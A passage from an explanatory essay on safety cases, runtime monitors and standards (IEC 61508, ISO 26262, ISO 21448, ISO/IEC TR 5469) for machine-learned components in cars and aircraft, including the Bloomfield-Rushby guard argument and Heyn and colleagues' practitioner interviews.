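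| Link | Claim | Main evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The list covers what the car can meet in these conditions | Hazard analysis, incident records | 5% |
| Readings | The sensors measure gap and speed accurately enough | Track tests | 2% |
| Property | An alarm given when the property says so is early enough | Proof from a model of the brakes and the road | 1% |
| Program | The program checks the property correctly on every trace | Machine-checked proof | 0.1% |

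The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts, 8.1 per cent. Perfecting the proof of the program would reduce this limit to 8 per cent, while a second hazard analysis that halved the first doubt would reduce it to 5.6 per cent. Engineers can't usually justify such exact figures, but even rough ones show where more work would help most.

The case also needs an argument that the smaller claims together are enough to support the main one. The claims in the table are not enough, because they leave out whether the brakes work. The engineers would have to add that claim, or state it as an assumption that other evidence supports. A missing claim is easy to overlook because each of the existing claims may have excellent evidence.

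Reviewers can record a doubt in the safety case as a "defeater", a specific reason why a claim might be false, such as "the road may be dry but covered with leaves". The engineers can refute it with tests on leaves, change the design, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why. Later readers can find the doubt next to the claim it threatens. Defeaters can also show what to monitor. If the whole argument assumes a dry road, and nobody can guarantee one, the car needs a monitor that checks for rain.

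There is no agreed form for this evidence. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a split between researchers who want safety cases that a computer can evaluate and others who see them mainly as a way for people to communicate. They agree that the case for an autonomous system has to change along with the system and its surroundings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and vehicles controlled by AI, similarly limits every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, task and environment. The most recent detailed guidance is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues' *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026).

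### Should trust rest on the guard or on the learned component?

When a machine-learned component controls the system, engineers have to decide how much of the safety case should depend on it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argued in 2024 that the case should depend as little as possible on the AI and as much as possible on simple guards. Conventional assurance requires engineers to understand a critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would surround the learned component with layers of simpler systems, at least some of which engineers can build and verify by conventional methods.

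Bloomfield and Rushby admit that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings. Auto GCAS can compare an aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, which requires no machine learning. But no map shows where pedestrians are, so a guard for a self-driving car has to find them in sensor data, often with the same kind of neural network it is supposed to guard against. For such cases, they suggest ways to depend less on any one network, such as using several different networks or dividing the operating conditions into small parts, each with its own narrower assumptions.

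The rival view is that the learned component also needs assurance. An engineer quoted in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) complained that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor", when it should come from the combination of the two. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the learned component and the monitor. The monitor could then be faster and interfere less, but developers would have to set requirements for the learned component and possibly for its training data.

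When the guard also relies on perception, it helps to divide the work of preventing accidents between the guard and the learned driver. Suppose the driver creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, the guard misses one such situation in 1,000, and the two fail independently. An accident then becomes possible once in a million hours. If only the guard improved, making this a hundred times rarer would require it to miss at most one situation in 100,000, and showing that with 99 per cent confidence would take about 460,000 tests without a miss. If the driver also improves tenfold, the guard can miss one in 10,000, which takes only about 46,000 tests to show. But the two may not fail independently, because a pedestrian in dark clothing at night is hard for both to see.

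For hazards that a simple program can recognise from trustworthy readings, Bloomfield and Rushby's position seems stronger, because a proof about the guard does not depend on the learned component. Troubitsyna and colleagues doubt that formal models of neural networks will ever be feasible, and see monitors as one of the better uses of formal methods. Only a learned system can recognise some hazards, such as a child about to step off the kerb, and for these there is little alternative to assuring the perception itself.

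Both views also need a safe fallback, which may be hard to verify. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that even stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or holding on to a person.

### What engineers report

Heyn and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners from five companies for 60 to 90 minutes each, mostly about cars and telecommunications. They identified 17 difficulties in specifying training data and monitors, some of which were about the choice of property. Five of the practitioners had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure and where to set the limits. The engineers did not know how a network's confidence score related to correct behaviour, and one asked, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

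A hazard analysis should identify what might cause a learned component to produce unsafe outputs, but four interviewees could observe only the component's inputs and outputs. When an output was wrong, they could not tell whether the component had misclassified an object or planned badly. In at least one case the obstacle was commercial, because the supplier would not disclose how its network worked. Without that knowledge, an analyst can still list unsafe outputs but has little basis for working out their causes.

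Others said that a car's computer has little spare capacity, so a monitor has to be small or run on separate hardware, and it can delay other tasks. One engineer said that passing detections through a second check was good for safety but reduced the share of real objects that the system reported. That loss could itself be a hazard if the car fails to brake for an object that the network had found.

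The study had only ten participants, and companies helped select them, so it cannot show how common these problems are. It is better evidence that competent engineers do not know how to write down the property a monitor should check, a difficulty that papers on generating monitors from a specification rarely discuss.

### What the standards require of a monitor

None of the main standards requires a perfect monitor. They set a tolerable level of risk, or a level of care in development, and a monitor is one way to achieve it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four integrity levels. Even at the highest, a system that acts on demand may fail dangerously on almost one demand in 10,000. The standard has no level for fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, a figure close to the limits British assessors place on reliability claims.

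In aviation, the failure rates and development levels described earlier also apply to monitors. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from 2021, describes how to assure a complex aircraft function by adding a monitor and a fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. This approach is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

For cars, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by faults. Its strictest target for hardware is that uncaught faults that could directly defeat a safety goal should make up no more than 1 per cent of the failure rate. The standard sets no failure rates for software, and one of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees objected to this. A carmaker that relies on a monitor to guard a less critical component must also show that the component cannot interfere with the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory.

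ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot detect a white lorry against a bright sky. It classifies driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Carmakers have to reduce the risk from hazardous situations, both known and unknown, to an acceptable level. Including unknown situations implies that any list of hazards will be incomplete. Troubitsyna and colleagues call the standard notoriously ambiguous about machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 was published in 2024, after Heyn and colleagues' interviews, and adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including on training data.

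The main document on AI in safety systems generally is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The last of these is a monitor beside a learned controller. TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no binding requirements, though Ladkin warns that courts may still treat it as the profession's view of good practice.

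Ladkin's main criticism of TR 5469 is that its description of an AI system does not fit some of the systems that most need a monitor. TR 5469 divides AI into a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which queries the model and produces something like a prediction. It treats the algorithm as ordinary software that existing standards can often handle. Ladkin compares this with adaptive flight control. In the 1990s, NASA landed an MD-11 airliner using only engine thrust to steer. By Ladkin's account, the pilots used their normal controls, and a neural network converted their inputs into thrust commands and kept learning during the flight.

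In such an aircraft, the learned component is the controller. Its outputs are commands to the engines, and a wrong command can cause a crash, so it cannot count as ordinary software with no safety role. Any monitor would have to sit between the controller and the engines. Ladkin calls the difference between predictions and commands irreconcilable, but also notes that TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output. This objection is therefore less conclusive than the one about where the learned component sits.

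Ladkin also objects that TR 5469 relies on the terms "model" and "algorithm" throughout its description without defining them, and that other international standards offer several definitions of "algorithm". Ladkin proposes asking instead whether a learned component's answers are accurate, whether it can show the reasoning behind them, and whether the questions put to it have definite answers. The last question also matters for monitors, because a property as vague as "about to cross" has the same problem as the airline's ambiguous policies.

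A successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, is in preparation, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and its title suggests that it will contain the binding requirements that TR 5469 lacks. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance, TS 22440 again covers conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and its scope has not changed from the original. The examples were only a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed voting on them on 11 April 2026, so their text could still change.
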